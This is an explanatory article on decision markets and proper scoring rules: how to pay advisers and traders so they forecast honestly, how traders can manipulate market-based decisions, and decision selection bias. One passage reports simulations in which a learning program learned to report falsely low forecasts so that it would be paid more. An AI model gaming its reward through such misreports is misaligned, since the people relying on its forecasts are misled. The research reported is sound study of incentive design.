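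The simple price list can reward the worse recommendation if the expected utility can be negative. Suppose the company has to choose between expected losses of 0.1 and 0.5. An honest adviser would earn 0.005 from the smaller loss and 0.125 from the larger one, so it would recommend the larger. A negative report gives the adviser a negative number of shares, which amounts to selling the project short, or betting on its failure. The company can fix this by starting the prices at the lowest possible utility. If that is −1, the company adds 1 to both m and y in the formula, and the adviser then earns 0.405 from the smaller loss and 0.125 from the larger one. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the ban on short selling to settings with several advisers.

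An adviser who ends up with no shares has no reason to prefer one action to another. The principal can avoid this by giving the adviser a few free shares at the start.

### Which preferences can a recommendation serve?

Some principals don't aim to maximize expected utility. Chen and colleagues worked out which principals can get their preferred action from a paid recommendation. They let the adviser forecast the full distribution of outcomes and asked how the principal must rank these distributions for that to be possible.

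They answer that the principal's ranking of distributions must have a convex weak utility representation. A weak utility representation is a function V that gives every distribution a number, with the higher number going to the preferred distribution whenever the principal strictly prefers one to another. V is convex if a mixture of two distributions never gets a number above the weighted average of their own numbers. Chen and colleagues also require V to have a supporting line at every point. The principal can then use V in the standard recipe for proper scoring rules. An honest adviser expects to earn V for the recommended action, and so recommends the action that the principal likes best. The adviser doesn't need to know the principal's preferences, because the payment formula already contains them.

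Expected utility qualifies, because a straight line counts as convex. So does a preference for high average profit and low variance. Suppose the company values a project at its average profit minus k times the variance. This function is convex, and the recipe turns it into the payment

y − k × (y − m)²,

where m is now the forecast of average profit. The adviser receives the profit minus a penalty for forecasting error. In the earlier example, solar had an average profit of 5 million and a variance of 5. With k = 0.2, the adviser expects 4 from solar and 4.5 from a hydroelectric plant that is certain to earn 4.5 million. The adviser recommends the hydroelectric plant, and this company agrees. The reward for accuracy that would mislead a company interested only in average profit is exactly right for one that dislikes variance to this degree.

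A sports league that always follows its adviser's recommendation cannot ensure an even match by paying the adviser according to who wins. Suppose the league must choose an opponent for the home team and wants the home team's chance of winning to be as close as possible to 50%. The adviser would have to expect a higher payment from a 50% match than from a 10% match or a 90% match. But an honest adviser's expected payment is a convex function of the home team's chance of winning, so under any formula at least one of the lopsided matches will pay the adviser as much as the even one, or more. If the league cares about close finishes, it can avoid this problem by paying more for a smaller winning margin, because it is then maximizing an expected value.

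Convexity also means that the principal never strictly prefers a random mixture of two actions to the better of the two, so the adviser can always recommend a single action. A hospital with one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients might prefer to toss a coin to be fair, but no payment based on which patient recovers could make an adviser strictly prefer to recommend the coin toss.

Chen and colleagues also show that if V is strictly convex, the principal can strictly reward an honest forecast of the whole distribution. With only two outcomes, success and failure, V can be p², where p is the chance of success, because p² is strictly convex and ranks actions in the same order as p. But with three or more outcomes, no strictly convex function ranks distributions by expected utility, by Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem.

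### An adviser who dislikes risk

All these results assume that the adviser cares only about the expected payment, which Chen and colleagues consider reasonable when the payment is fairly small. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show how an adviser who also cares about risk may misreport. An analyst paid by a Brier rule with a maximum of 100 believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. Reporting 75% earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% earns 75 in either case, so a sufficiently cautious analyst reports 50% to avoid the risk.

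Shares are risky too. Under the payment m × y − m²/2, an adviser who honestly reports a 60% chance of success gains 0.42 if the project succeeds and loses 0.18 if it fails. If the adviser's utility from a payment z is −e^(−z), a standard model of risk aversion, the adviser does best by reporting about 48% instead.

With only two possible outcomes, the adviser still recommends the best option, because anyone who prefers more money to less wants the highest chance of the larger payment. With more outcomes, the adviser may not. An adviser paid one percent of earnings would get either nothing or $100,000 from a project equally likely to earn nothing or $10 million, and $45,000 from a project certain to earn $4.5 million. Many people would recommend the second project for the certain payment, even though the first earns more on average.

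If the principal knows how the adviser feels about risk, it can set each payment so that the adviser's utility from the money equals the score under the original rule, plus a constant if necessary. The adviser then maximizes expected utility by maximizing the expected score, as before. Liu and Saona credit this idea to Fang and colleagues (2010) and work out all the proper rules for advisers with exponential utility, the type in the 48% example.

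The principal can learn much less if it doesn't know how risk-averse the adviser is. For forecasts of success or failure, Liu and Saona prove that only two kinds of rule are proper for every degree of risk aversion in this family, leaving aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%. One kind ignores the report. The other pays a higher fixed amount if the outcome that the adviser called more likely occurs and a lower one if it doesn't, so the principal learns only which side of 50% the adviser's forecast is on. The first kind is more useful to a principal who wants a recommendation, because a fixed bonus for success still leads the adviser to recommend the action most likely to succeed.

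A lottery can recover the forecast as well. Liu and Saona cite a result by Lambert (2011) that a principal can elicit exact probabilities by randomizing over fixed money prizes. With utilities and reports between 0 and 1, the principal could give the adviser a single prize with probability

1/2 + m × y − m²/2.

In the example with expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an adviser who recommends the better action and honestly reports its expected utility has a 68% chance of winning the prize. Reporting 0.7 for that action lowers the chance to 67.5%, and recommending the worse action with an honest report lowers it to 58%. An adviser who only wants the best chance of winning will therefore recommend the better action and report honestly, however much they dislike risk.

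### Who measures the result?

The principal must also be able to put a number on the result. It can wait and value only the outcome that occurs, as long as the adviser can predict how it will do so. But the adviser will recommend whatever scores best on the principal's measure. If the company pays according to first-year profit, it will learn which plant is best in the first year, even if it plans to run the plant for twenty years.

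The adviser must not be able to tamper with the measurement. Chen and colleagues assume that advisers influence the outcome only through their advice. They contrast this with work by Shi and colleagues (2009), who designed payments that lead forecasters to take only helpful actions when they can affect the outcome directly. Shares can also encourage helpful actions, since an adviser who owns part of a solar plant gains by helping it run well, but the adviser gains just as much by making the plant's accounts look better than they are.

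Suppose the better action is worth 0.6 and the worse one 0.4, but the adviser can inflate the measured result of the worse action by 0.3. By recommending the worse action and forecasting 0.7, the adviser expects to earn 0.245 instead of 0.18. Comparing forecasts with results would not expose the manipulation, because the recorded results would average 0.7, as forecast. The principal needs a measure of y that the adviser cannot influence.

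## Can choosing at random restore honest forecasts for every option?

A principal that always follows a recommendation learns nothing reliable about the actions it rejects, but it can learn about them if it leaves part of the decision to chance. Chen and Kash showed in 2011 that if every action has some chance of being taken, the principal can make honesty strictly best for all the forecasts at once. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues gave a simple way to do this by dividing each score by the chance that the principal would take the action. They also proved that a decision market can't achieve this if some action might have no chance of being taken.

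### Dividing by the chance of being chosen

Suppose the adviser gives solar a 50% chance of success and wind a 25% chance. The company has a 90% chance of building the plant with the better forecast and a 10% chance of building the other. It pays the adviser by the quadratic score, the form of the Brier rule that works for any number of outcomes. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.5 if the company builds solar and 0.625 if it builds wind.

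Without any scaling, an honest adviser has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.625 = 0.5125. If the adviser instead forecasts just under 25% for solar, wind becomes the favorite. The company will still build solar one time in ten, and the false forecast then has an expected score of only 0.375. But lying raises the adviser's overall expected score to 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.60.

Othman and Sandholm were therefore right that a small amount of randomness does not help by itself. A more even split doesn't solve the problem either. With a 51 to 49 split, an adviser who believes the chances are 30% for solar and 29% for wind still gains slightly by reporting a forecast for solar just below the one for wind.

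Now suppose the company divides each score by the chance it gave to the plant it built.

| Report | Expected score if solar is built | Expected score if wind is built | Total without scaling | Total with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: solar 50%, wind 25% | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5125 | 1.125 |
| Solar just under 25%, wind 25% | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The scaled totals are just the sums of the two expected scores. In general, the adviser's expected payment is the sum over all actions of

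(chance of the action) × (expected score for its forecast) ÷ (chance of the action),

and the chances cancel. The adviser expects as much as if the company could build every plant and score every forecast. Steering the decision no longer brings any gain, and a strictly proper score makes each lie costly.

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the mark on the graded question by its chance, because a student's expected mark is then the same as if the assistant had graded everything.

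Because the chances cancel, the adviser doesn't need to know them. The principal can read the forecasts before deciding how likely to make each action. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters only have to trust that every action will have some chance of being chosen.

### Why no action can be ruled out

A decision rule has full support if it gives every action a positive chance, whatever the forecasts. Chen and colleagues call a decision rule and a payment formula a strictly proper pair if an honest forecast has a strictly higher expected score than any other, and no forecast's expected score depends on the principal's final chances of choosing each action. The definition suits markets, where later traders may change the forecasts used to make the decision.

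Every strictly proper pair has full support. The proof extends the earlier argument about two advisers who agree about solar but disagree about wind. Suppose some set of final forecasts leads the company to give wind no chance. With those forecasts fixed, any given report earns both advisers the same expected score, so their differing honest reports cannot each be the only best one.

The result for a single adviser is slightly weaker, because the adviser's own report sets the chances. Chen and Kash give an example in which the principal chooses each action with a chance proportional to its forecast probability of success. Forecasts of 50% and 25% would lead the company to build solar two times in three. For forecasts p₁ and p₂, the company pays

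2(p₁ + p₂) − p₁² − p₂² after a success, and −p₁² − p₂² after a failure.

If the adviser's true beliefs are q₁ and q₂, the expected payment works out to

q₁² + q₂² − (p₁ − q₁)² − (p₂ − q₂)²,

so every lie costs something. An adviser who is certain that wind would fail reports zero, and the company never builds it. An adviser who gives wind a 1% chance would lose 0.0001 by reporting zero. So the rule can exclude an action and still be strictly proper for one adviser. Chen and colleagues prove that such exclusions are always exceptional. Arbitrarily close to any report that rules out an action, there is another that gives every action a chance.

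The same payment fails in a market, where each trader receives the score for their own forecast minus the score for the previous one. Suppose the market forecasts are 80% for one action and 70% for the other, and the next trader agrees with both. Chen and Kash show that this trader does best by changing both to 75%. This lowers the trader's own expected score by 0.005, but it also makes the worse action more likely to be chosen, which lowers the previous forecast's expected score by 0.01. The trader therefore gains 0.005, and the principal can no longer tell which action is better. Chen and Kash conclude that "simply adding randomness is not a panacea." Dividing each score by the chance of choosing the action taken removes this gain, because the previous forecast's expected score then no longer depends on how likely each action is to be chosen.

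With one adviser and two outcomes, the principal can also get honest forecasts without dividing. It can combine the 90/10 split with Othman and Sandholm's rule, under which an honest adviser expects p² from an action with a chance p of success. An adviser who is honest about solar and wind then expects 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.0625, or about 0.23, while one who talks solar down to just under 25% expects about 0.08. The bonus for success makes the adviser want the better action to be the favorite, and the random choice means that either forecast may be tested. No payment exceeds 1. But a false forecast for wind costs the adviser only a tenth of what it would if the company were sure to build wind, or a hundredth if the chance of building it is 1%, so an adviser who has to do any work to form that forecast may not bother.

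### What randomizing costs

The most obvious drawback is that the principal must sometimes take an action it believes to be worse. In the example, the 90/10 split lowers the company's chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. That may be acceptable for a business that makes thousands of small decisions, such as which advertisement to show, but it is much harder to accept for a single large investment or when an option could kill someone.

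Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used simulations to measure both the benefit and the drawback of choosing at random. A principal picked one of two urns, aiming for the type with mostly red balls. Between 3 and 15 learning programs were each given the color of one ball drawn from an urn, and they forecast the urns' types in turn. The principal picked the urn with the better forecast 90% of the time and divided each score by the probability of picking the urn that was chosen. The programs learned to make forecasts close to the best possible, given all the balls drawn. But the principal picked the right type less often than a principal with the same information who always chose the urn with the better forecast.

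Wang and Pfeiffer also tried a single program with a principal that always picked the urn with the more favorable forecast. Most runs still produced accurate forecasts, but in some the program learned to report a falsely low forecast for one urn after seeing a red ball from the other. The ball had improved its forecast only for the urn it came from, so the program was paid more if the principal picked that urn. The programs in the honest runs earned less than they could have because they had not found this lie, which is hard to reach by small adjustments. Their honesty therefore doesn't show that the incentive was sound.

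The second drawback is the size of the payments. If the company gives wind a 1% chance of being chosen, it must multiply the score for wind by 100. After an honest forecast of 25%, the adviser would receive 87.50 if the company built wind and it failed, and would owe 12.50 if it succeeded. The adviser's average earnings from the wind forecast are still 0.625, but 99 times in 100 the forecast earns nothing. A fixed fee can ensure that the adviser never owes money, but it cannot narrow the gap of 100 between the two payments. An adviser who dislikes risk might well distort the forecast to narrow that gap.

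As the smallest chance approaches zero, the principal's worst possible loss grows without limit. Chen and colleagues therefore set a minimum chance for each action by dividing the largest unscaled payment the adviser could earn for that action's forecast by the principal's budget. With a budget of 50, the company would need to give wind at least 0.875/50, or 1.75%, and solar at least 0.5/50, or 1%. It can give all the remaining probability to solar, for a total of 98.25%. Since the expected payment doesn't depend on the chances, a risk-neutral principal has no reason to randomize more than its budget requires.

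The company could sell contracts instead of paying scores. In Wang and Pfeiffer's design, a contract on wind's success pays only if the company builds wind and it succeeds. The payout is 1 divided by wind's chance of being built, or 10 if that chance is 10%. A trader who gives wind a 25% chance of success values the contract at 0.25, as in an ordinary prediction market. Buyers can't lose more than they paid, so the company doesn't have to collect debts from them. But they don't know the exact payout when they buy, and their wind contracts will probably pay nothing because the plant probably won't be built. The company still has to cover the rare large payouts, and *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a way to pass that risk to an insurer.

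The hardest requirement may be committing to the draw, because once the forecasts are in, the company would rather build solar than draw lots. If advisers expect it to ignore the draw whenever the draw favors wind, they have no reason to be honest about wind. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who is choosing between two developers and must be willing to risk hiring the slower one. They call this "simply not credible behavior" and say practical decision markets will probably need something more believable. The economist Robin Hanson, who first proposed decision markets, has suggested a milder form, in which the principal rejects some otherwise acceptable proposals at random. In any version, someone has to make the principal abide by the result.

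### Forecasting a survey instead of the outcome

The principal could avoid random decisions by scoring the forecasts against something it will observe whichever action it takes. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes this approach. The principal has its own imperfect evidence about the actions, such as a confidential site survey, and pays advisers to forecast that evidence. Oesterheld and Conitzer's principal could also buy an honest forecast of a survey, but here the principal uses the forecast to work out what the adviser believes about the plant.

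Suppose a survey is favorable two times in three if the plant would succeed and one time in three if it would fail, as in Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations. An adviser who believes that the plant has a chance q of success should expect a favorable survey with probability

(2/3) × q + (1/3) × (1 − q) = (1 + q)/3.

For solar at 50%, that is 50%, and for wind at 25%, it is about 42%. The company can reverse the formula to recover the adviser's beliefs, combine them with its own survey results, and build whichever plant looks better, without choosing at random. The adviser's payment depends only on the survey, so under a strictly proper score the adviser maximizes their expected payment by reporting honestly. The company can also pay the adviser without waiting years for the plant's results.

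If the company has surveyed only one site, the advisers must not know which one when they report, because their forecasts for the other site would then earn nothing. The company may therefore end up choosing at random which site to survey, instead of randomizing the decision itself. A bad draw does much less harm in the survey than in the decision.

The incentive is weaker than with real outcomes. An adviser who misstates the chance of success by 30 points changes the forecast of the survey by only 10 points, so under a quadratic score the penalty is a ninth as large. The company could offset this by multiplying the payments by nine. Knowledge that the survey cannot reflect is a harder problem. An adviser may know that electricity prices are about to fall, but a survey of wind speeds will come out the same either way, so the company would pay nothing for this information and might not hear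 it. Wang and Pfeiffer's model rules this out by assuming that the survey result depends only on whether the plant would succeed. It also assumes that the company's evidence is independent of the advisers' evidence, given whether the plant would succeed, that the company knows or can learn how reliable the survey is, and that the company reports the result truthfully when it pays.

In the simulations, three learning programs forecast the principal's signal, and the principal learned to use their forecasts. After about five million rounds, the principal's decisions were as good as those of a calculation with access to every signal.

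Wang and Pfeiffer suggest two methods for a principal with no evidence of its own. It can give one adviser a share of the profits in return for that adviser's evidence, and pay the others to forecast that evidence. Or it can ask two advisers for their evidence and reward them for agreeing, with a penalty, based on earlier tasks, for agreement that would have occurred anyway. The second method needs no outcome, but each of the two advisers has a reason to be honest only if the other is. Both methods fail if the people who supply the evidence collude with those who forecast it.

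### Keeping advisers unsure of the choice

Drawing lots works because the adviser can't be sure which action the principal will take. York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, get this uncertainty from the other advisers instead. A lender asks several people in a community how likely each of their neighbors is to repay a loan. The advisers report without seeing one another's answers, and the lender lends to the borrowers with the highest weighted average forecasts. The reports determine the lender's choice without any randomness, but no adviser can predict it.

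For every loan that is repaid, each adviser receives a bonus equal to their weight in the average. Each adviser also pays a charge equal to the amount by which their report reduces the other advisers' expected bonuses, calculated from the others' reports. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, which economists developed for auctions.

York and colleagues give an example with one loan, two borrowers and three advisers of equal weight.

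| | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Adviser 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First borrower | 70% | 40% | 60% | 56.7% |
| Second borrower | 40% | 85% | 40% | 55% |

If everyone is honest, the first borrower gets the loan. Adviser 2 expects a bonus of 0.4/3, or about 0.133, and pays no charge, because the other two would have chosen the same borrower. Adviser 2 could get the loan for the second borrower by reporting 0% for the first, and would then expect a bonus of 0.85/3, or about 0.283. But the others' expected bonuses would fall from 1.3/3 to 0.8/3, so adviser 2 would pay a charge of about 0.167 and be left with about 0.117. Lying would therefore lose adviser 2 about 0.017, the difference between the two averages.

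This holds in general because an adviser's expected payment, after the charge, is the total of the weighted averages for the chosen borrowers, minus an amount that the adviser's report can't change. The adviser therefore wants the lender to choose the borrowers with the highest weighted averages, and the lender does so if the adviser is honest. Lying never raises the adviser's expected payment, whatever the other advisers report.

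The method relies on the adviser's uncertainty about the other advisers' reports to make honesty strictly better than lying. Most small lies change nothing, but with some combinations of the other reports they would move the loan to a worse borrower. An adviser who thinks every combination is possible therefore expects to lose by lying. York and colleagues prove this for three or more advisers, provided no adviser has too much weight. For instance, if the lender requires at least a 60% chance of repayment, each adviser's weight must be below 40%. If the lender sets no such threshold and has too little money for every borrower, an adviser could raise or lower all their forecasts by the same amount without affecting the choice.

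This is compatible with the full-support theorem because the theorem requires honesty to be strictly best whatever the final chances of each choice, while York and colleagues require it to be strictly best only on average over what the other advisers might say. The lender never tests the forecasts for rejected borrowers, so an adviser is honest about them only because they might have decided who got the loan. This incentive can be very small. If an adviser with a weight of one third misstates a forecast by 3 points, the average moves by 1 point. That matters only if two borrowers' averages are within 1 point of each other, and even then the adviser loses less than 0.01.

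York and colleagues also assume that the advisers share a known view of what the others might believe, and that the others' beliefs about a borrower don't change their own. But an adviser might reason that their report will matter only if the others have doubts, and treat those doubts as evidence. The method also requires that advisers don't coordinate or care who gets the loan. York and colleagues had begun a trial with 100 agricultural borrowers in Uganda, and lenders had already raised the concern that people might misreport to help their friends.

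## How can a trader profit by misleading a decision market?

Robin Hanson's original decision market has no random element. Hanson first posted the idea in April 1996, and recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026) that it combined two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at pooling what many people know and that information is mainly valuable when it informs a specific decision. An early description, *Policy Markets*, gives the example of bets on whether the United States will go to war that are refunded if Clinton is not elected. The price of these bets estimates the chance of war under Clinton. Comparing it with the price of similar bets that count only if Clinton loses shows whether traders think electing Clinton makes war more likely.

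For the energy company, the design would work like this:

1. The company opens one market for solar and one for wind. A share in the solar market pays $1 if the company builds solar and the plant makes money, and nothing if the plant loses money.
2. People trade until the markets close. Their trades in the solar market count only if the company builds solar, so a trader who gives solar a two in three chance of success will pay up to 67 cents for a share, even if the company seems unlikely to build it.
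3. The company builds the plant with the higher final price.
4. The company pays the holders of winning shares in that plant's market. It cancels all the trades in the other market and returns the money.

### Paying only for improvements

Someone who knows a lot about wind farms may find nobody willing to trade with them. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) solves this problem with a market scoring rule. The sponsor posts an opening forecast, and anyone can replace the current forecast with their own at any time. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score for their own forecast and pays the score for the forecast they replaced.

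Suppose the sponsor opens at 50% and uses the Brier rule. One trader lowers the forecast to 40%, another raises it to 70%, and the plant succeeds. The three forecasts score 0.75, 0.64 and 0.91, so the trader who said 40% loses 0.11 and the trader who said 70% gains 0.27. The sponsor pays 0.16 in total, the last score minus the opening score. The scores in between cancel, so the number of traders doesn't affect the total if the final forecast is the same. A trader who agrees with the current forecast leaves it alone and earns nothing.

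In an ordinary prediction market, this gives traders a reason to forecast honestly. A trader can't change the score of the forecast they replaced, so they do best by maximizing the score of their own.

The sponsor can run the same scheme as a share market. An automated market maker, a program that always accepts trades, quotes a price and raises it as people buy. If the price rises by 0.10 for every 0.1 of a share sold, a trader who moves it from 0.50 to 0.70 buys 0.2 of a share at an average price of 0.60. The trader gains 0.08 if the plant succeeds and loses 0.12 if it fails. Both amounts are half what they would be in the Brier version.

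### Talking up the worse action

Othman and Sandholm showed what can go wrong when a principal uses such markets to decide. In their example, applied here to solar and wind, the current prices are 0.80 for solar and 0.20 for wind. The last trader knows that the true chances of success are 0.80 for solar and 0.75 for wind. Solar is the better choice and its price is right, but the price of wind is much too low.

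An honest trader would raise the price of wind to 0.75. The company would then build solar and cancel the trades in wind, so the trader would earn nothing for correcting a large error.

If the trader instead keeps buying until the price of wind passes 0.80, the company builds wind, and its chance of success falls from 80% to 75%. With the market maker just described, the trader has bought about 0.6 of a share at an average price of 0.50. Each share is worth 0.75, so the expected profit is 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15. The purchases between 0.75 and 0.80 lose only about 0.001.

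A decision market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast, so a trader prefers the action whose price they have improved most, whereas a single adviser paid by an ordinary scoring rule prefers the most predictable action. For the same reason, Othman and Sandholm's bonus for success, which works for a single adviser, has no effect in a decision market. The trader receives the bonus as part of their own score and pays it back as part of the score for the previous forecast.

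Other well-informed traders would not correct this, even if they had time. Suppose a newcomer who knows the true chances finds solar at 0.80 and wind at 0.81. Wind is overpriced, but if the newcomer sells it until its price falls below 0.80, the company builds solar and cancels the sales. The newcomer can earn about 0.0005 by lowering wind to just above 0.80, and has no reason to go further. The company would still build wind, however many informed traders followed.

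### Talking down the better action

Chen and colleagues give an example in which the trader lies about the better action instead. The market gives solar a two in three chance of making a profit and wind a two in five chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one in three chance. If the trader reports these beliefs honestly, the company builds wind. The trader hasn't improved the forecast for wind, so the payment is zero.

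The trader can do better by also claiming that wind has no chance of a profit. The company then builds solar, and under the quadratic score the trader expects 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast from two in three to one in three. The trader loses nothing by lying about wind, however extreme the lie, because the company cancels that market. By the trader's estimate, the company now has a one in three chance of a profit, when building wind would have given it two in five.

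This trick works only if the manipulator trades last. Otherwise, another trader who gives wind a 40% chance would raise its forecast from zero to 40%, get the company to build it, and expect to earn 0.32. Later traders have a reason to correct a falsely low price, because doing so can get the action chosen. Correcting a falsely high price can get the action rejected, in which case the correction pays nothing. A manipulator who isn't sure of trading last is therefore safer raising the price of the worse action.

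### Limiting the damage

Othman and Sandholm proved that every pricing rule of this kind is open to manipulation if the principal takes the action with the highest final price. Suppose solar's price is right, wind's true chance is very slightly lower than solar's, and wind's price is far too low. A trader who corrects wind's price honestly earns nothing, because the principal still chooses solar. If the trader instead raises wind's price just above solar's, the principal chooses wind. The new price only slightly overstates wind's chance, so the trader earns almost the full reward for correcting it, and that reward is positive under any pricing rule that rewards accuracy.

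Chen and colleagues extended the result to every decision rule without full support. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still cites Othman and Sandholm's finding as a reason that using markets to make real-world decisions looks hard.

The pricing rule affects how bad an action a trader can profit from promoting, and Othman and Sandholm looked for rules that limit the damage. To raise wind's price above solar's, the trader has to buy every share offered between the two prices. This is profitable only if the average price of those shares is below wind's true chance of success. If each share bought raises the price by the same amount, the average is halfway between the two starting prices. For example, if wind starts at zero and solar is at 0.80, the average is 0.40, so the trader can profit from promoting wind as long as its true chance is above 0.40.

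A market maker can therefore protect the principal by selling few shares at low prices and many at high ones, so that the average price a trader pays is close to the final price. For example, if the number of shares on offer at each price is proportional to the eighth power of the price, the average is always at least 90% of the final price. Overstating an action's chance of success is then profitable only if the action is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best one.

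The common logarithmic market maker, based on the logarithmic scoring rule, does the opposite at low prices. In its standard form, it sells about 4.6 shares for about one cent in total as the price rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. These cheap shares can make up for heavy overpayment later. The table shows how good wind must really be for a trader to profit from pushing its price past solar's at 0.80.

| Wind's starting price | Straight-line prices | Logarithmic market maker | Eighth-power rule |
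|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

The figure in the logarithmic column falls towards zero as the starting price does. There is no worst-case bound, because a trader could profit from getting the company to choose an almost hopeless action if the market had previously rated it even lower. The sponsor's financial loss does have a bound, which is 0.69 under the logarithmic rule if the market opens at 50%.

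Limiting the damage makes the market less informative about weak options. The eighth-power rule pays about 20,000 times as much for correcting a forecast from 80% to 90% as for correcting one from 20% to 30%. The rule also limits only exaggeration, so the last trader can still lower solar's forecast almost to zero at no cost. This makes it profitable to promote any underpriced alternative, however bad.

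### What the principal can pay several advisers for

Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what any payment scheme for several advisers could achieve, market or not. They assume that the advisers start with the same beliefs and differ only in their private evidence. They also require the scheme to have an equilibrium in which the principal always takes the best action given everyone's evidence.

Suppose that, given the other advisers' reports, one adviser could still hold any belief about the actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this adviser's payment must then be a proper decision scoring rule. Apart from edge cases, the principal must therefore pay each adviser as it would pay a sole adviser, with shares in its project at rising prices.

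No adviser may therefore profit if the project fails, so the ban on short selling also applies when there are several advisers. But the ban alone would not fix Hanson's design. The trader in Othman and Sandholm's example only buys shares, and wants the company to build the wind plant because the shares pay only if it does. Under a proper decision scoring rule, the adviser's shares pay according to the project's success whichever plant the company builds.

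The theorem also means that the principal can't pay advisers according to how far they change its mind. Suppose the company currently expects a utility of 0.6 from solar and 0.4 from wind. One adviser's evidence confirms both figures. Another's would show that solar is worth only 0.2 and wind 0.6. If the two pieces of evidence imply the same beliefs about what the other advisers know, both advisers must earn the same expected payment, because the best action is worth 0.6 either way. Under the simple price list, each would earn 0.18, whereas a prediction market would pay the first adviser nothing for confirming the current estimates. Only the second adviser's evidence would make the company switch from solar to wind, which raises its expected utility by 0.4.

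The only way Oesterheld and Conitzer see to pay more for useful evidence is to set the reward before the evidence comes in. The company could give each adviser shares or a fee in proportion to what it would pay to learn that adviser's evidence. An adviser whose evidence is expected to be worthless could then get nothing.

Some schemes meet these conditions. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, each adviser reveals their evidence and lists what they would recommend for every combination of the others' evidence. The principal works out each adviser's recommendation, follows the majority, and pays everyone by a proper decision scoring rule. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, though the lists would soon become very long in practice.

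The principal has more freedom in paying advisers if one of them sometimes knows for certain which action is best, and the principal always follows that adviser when they do. The principal can then use the Brier rule to pay another adviser for a full forecast of the chosen action's outcome, because that forecast cannot change the choice.

### Trading shares when the choice is partly random

Choosing the action at random and scaling the payments removes the last trader's reason to steer the decision. Wang and Pfeiffer do the same with tradable shares, where each winning share pays 1 divided by the probability that the chosen action would be selected. Buyers of shares in a rejected action don't get their money back, as they would in Hanson's design. They prove that this is the only fixed payout per share that gives traders the same expected profit as the scaled scoring rule for every possible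 trade.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose the company builds the plant with the higher price 90% of the time. The honest trader raises the wind plant's price from 0.20 to 0.75 by buying 0.55 of a share for about 0.26. If the company builds the wind plant and it succeeds, the trader receives 5.5. The chance of this is 7.5%, and otherwise the trader loses the 0.26, so the expected profit is 0.151. If the trader raises the price to 0.81 instead, the company will probably build the wind plant, and the shares will pay less but more often. The expected profit falls to 0.149, so the trader no longer gains by lying.

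The drawback is added risk. In an ordinary prediction market, one share in success and one in failure together always pay $1. Here, if the company has a 10% chance of building wind, the pair pays $10 when it does and nothing when it doesn't. In effect, the pair is a lottery ticket with a fair price of $1. Wang and Pfeiffer show that trading shares amounts to being paid by the scaled scoring rule and also buying such tickets.

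The company can't know its worst loss in advance, because it doesn't control how many shares people will buy in the action it ends up taking. It can limit this loss by buying tickets of its own from an insurer, since the tickets pay out when it owes traders the most.

Even with random choice, the guarantee of honesty covers only myopic traders, who consider the profit on each trade without thinking about later ones. Suppose the price of wind is 0.50 and a trader knows that the true chance is 0.75. Buying up to 0.75 immediately would earn an expected profit of about 0.03. But the trader could first sell until the price falls to 0.30, at an expected loss of 0.07. If other traders take this as bad news about wind and push the price down to 0.20, the trader can then buy up to 0.75 for an expected gain of 0.15. The two trades together have an expected profit of about 0.08.

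Traders can also profit by misleading others in ordinary prediction markets. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under certain conditions, these markets still eventually reflect everything the traders know. Because scaled payments give traders the same expected profits as in ordinary prediction markets, Wang and Pfeiffer argue that existing results about strategic trading also apply to decision markets.

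## Do market forecasts show what a decision would cause, and what have trials found?

Even when every trader is honest, the prices in a decision market can favor the wrong action. A share in the wind market counts only if the company builds a wind plant, so its price estimates the chance of success given that the company builds one. But the company needs to know the chance that a wind plant would succeed if it decided to build one. Statisticians write the first as P(success | wind) and the second as P(success | do(wind)). The two differ when the company's choice itself gives a clue about how the plant will do.

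### Honest prices that point the wrong way

Suppose the company is negotiating a long-term contract to sell its electricity, and traders think it has an even chance of success. The managers will know the result before they choose which plant to build, and will then build whichever has the better prospects.

| | Solar's chance of profit | Wind's chance of profit | Managers build |
|---|---|---|---|
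| With the contract | 70% | 80% | Wind |
| Without the contract | 50% | 20% | Solar |
| Average | 60% | 50% | |

The managers will build wind only if they have the contract, so a wind share is worth 80 cents. They will build solar only if they don't, so a solar share is worth 50 cents. Each price is an accurate forecast of the chance of a profit if the company builds that plant. But anyone who knows no more than the traders should prefer solar, which has a 60% chance of a profit on average, against 50% for wind. If the company's board relied on the prices and ordered the managers to build wind with or without the contract, it would cut the chance of a profit from 65% to 50%.

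Robin Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he gives the example of a board deciding whether to dismiss its CEO. Traders have only a rough idea of what the company's shares would be worth with and without the CEO, but the board will know both values exactly. The market prices favor keeping the CEO, although the traders' information favors dismissal. Hanson built the example as a worst case and varied the relation between the two values to argue that such reversals are rare.

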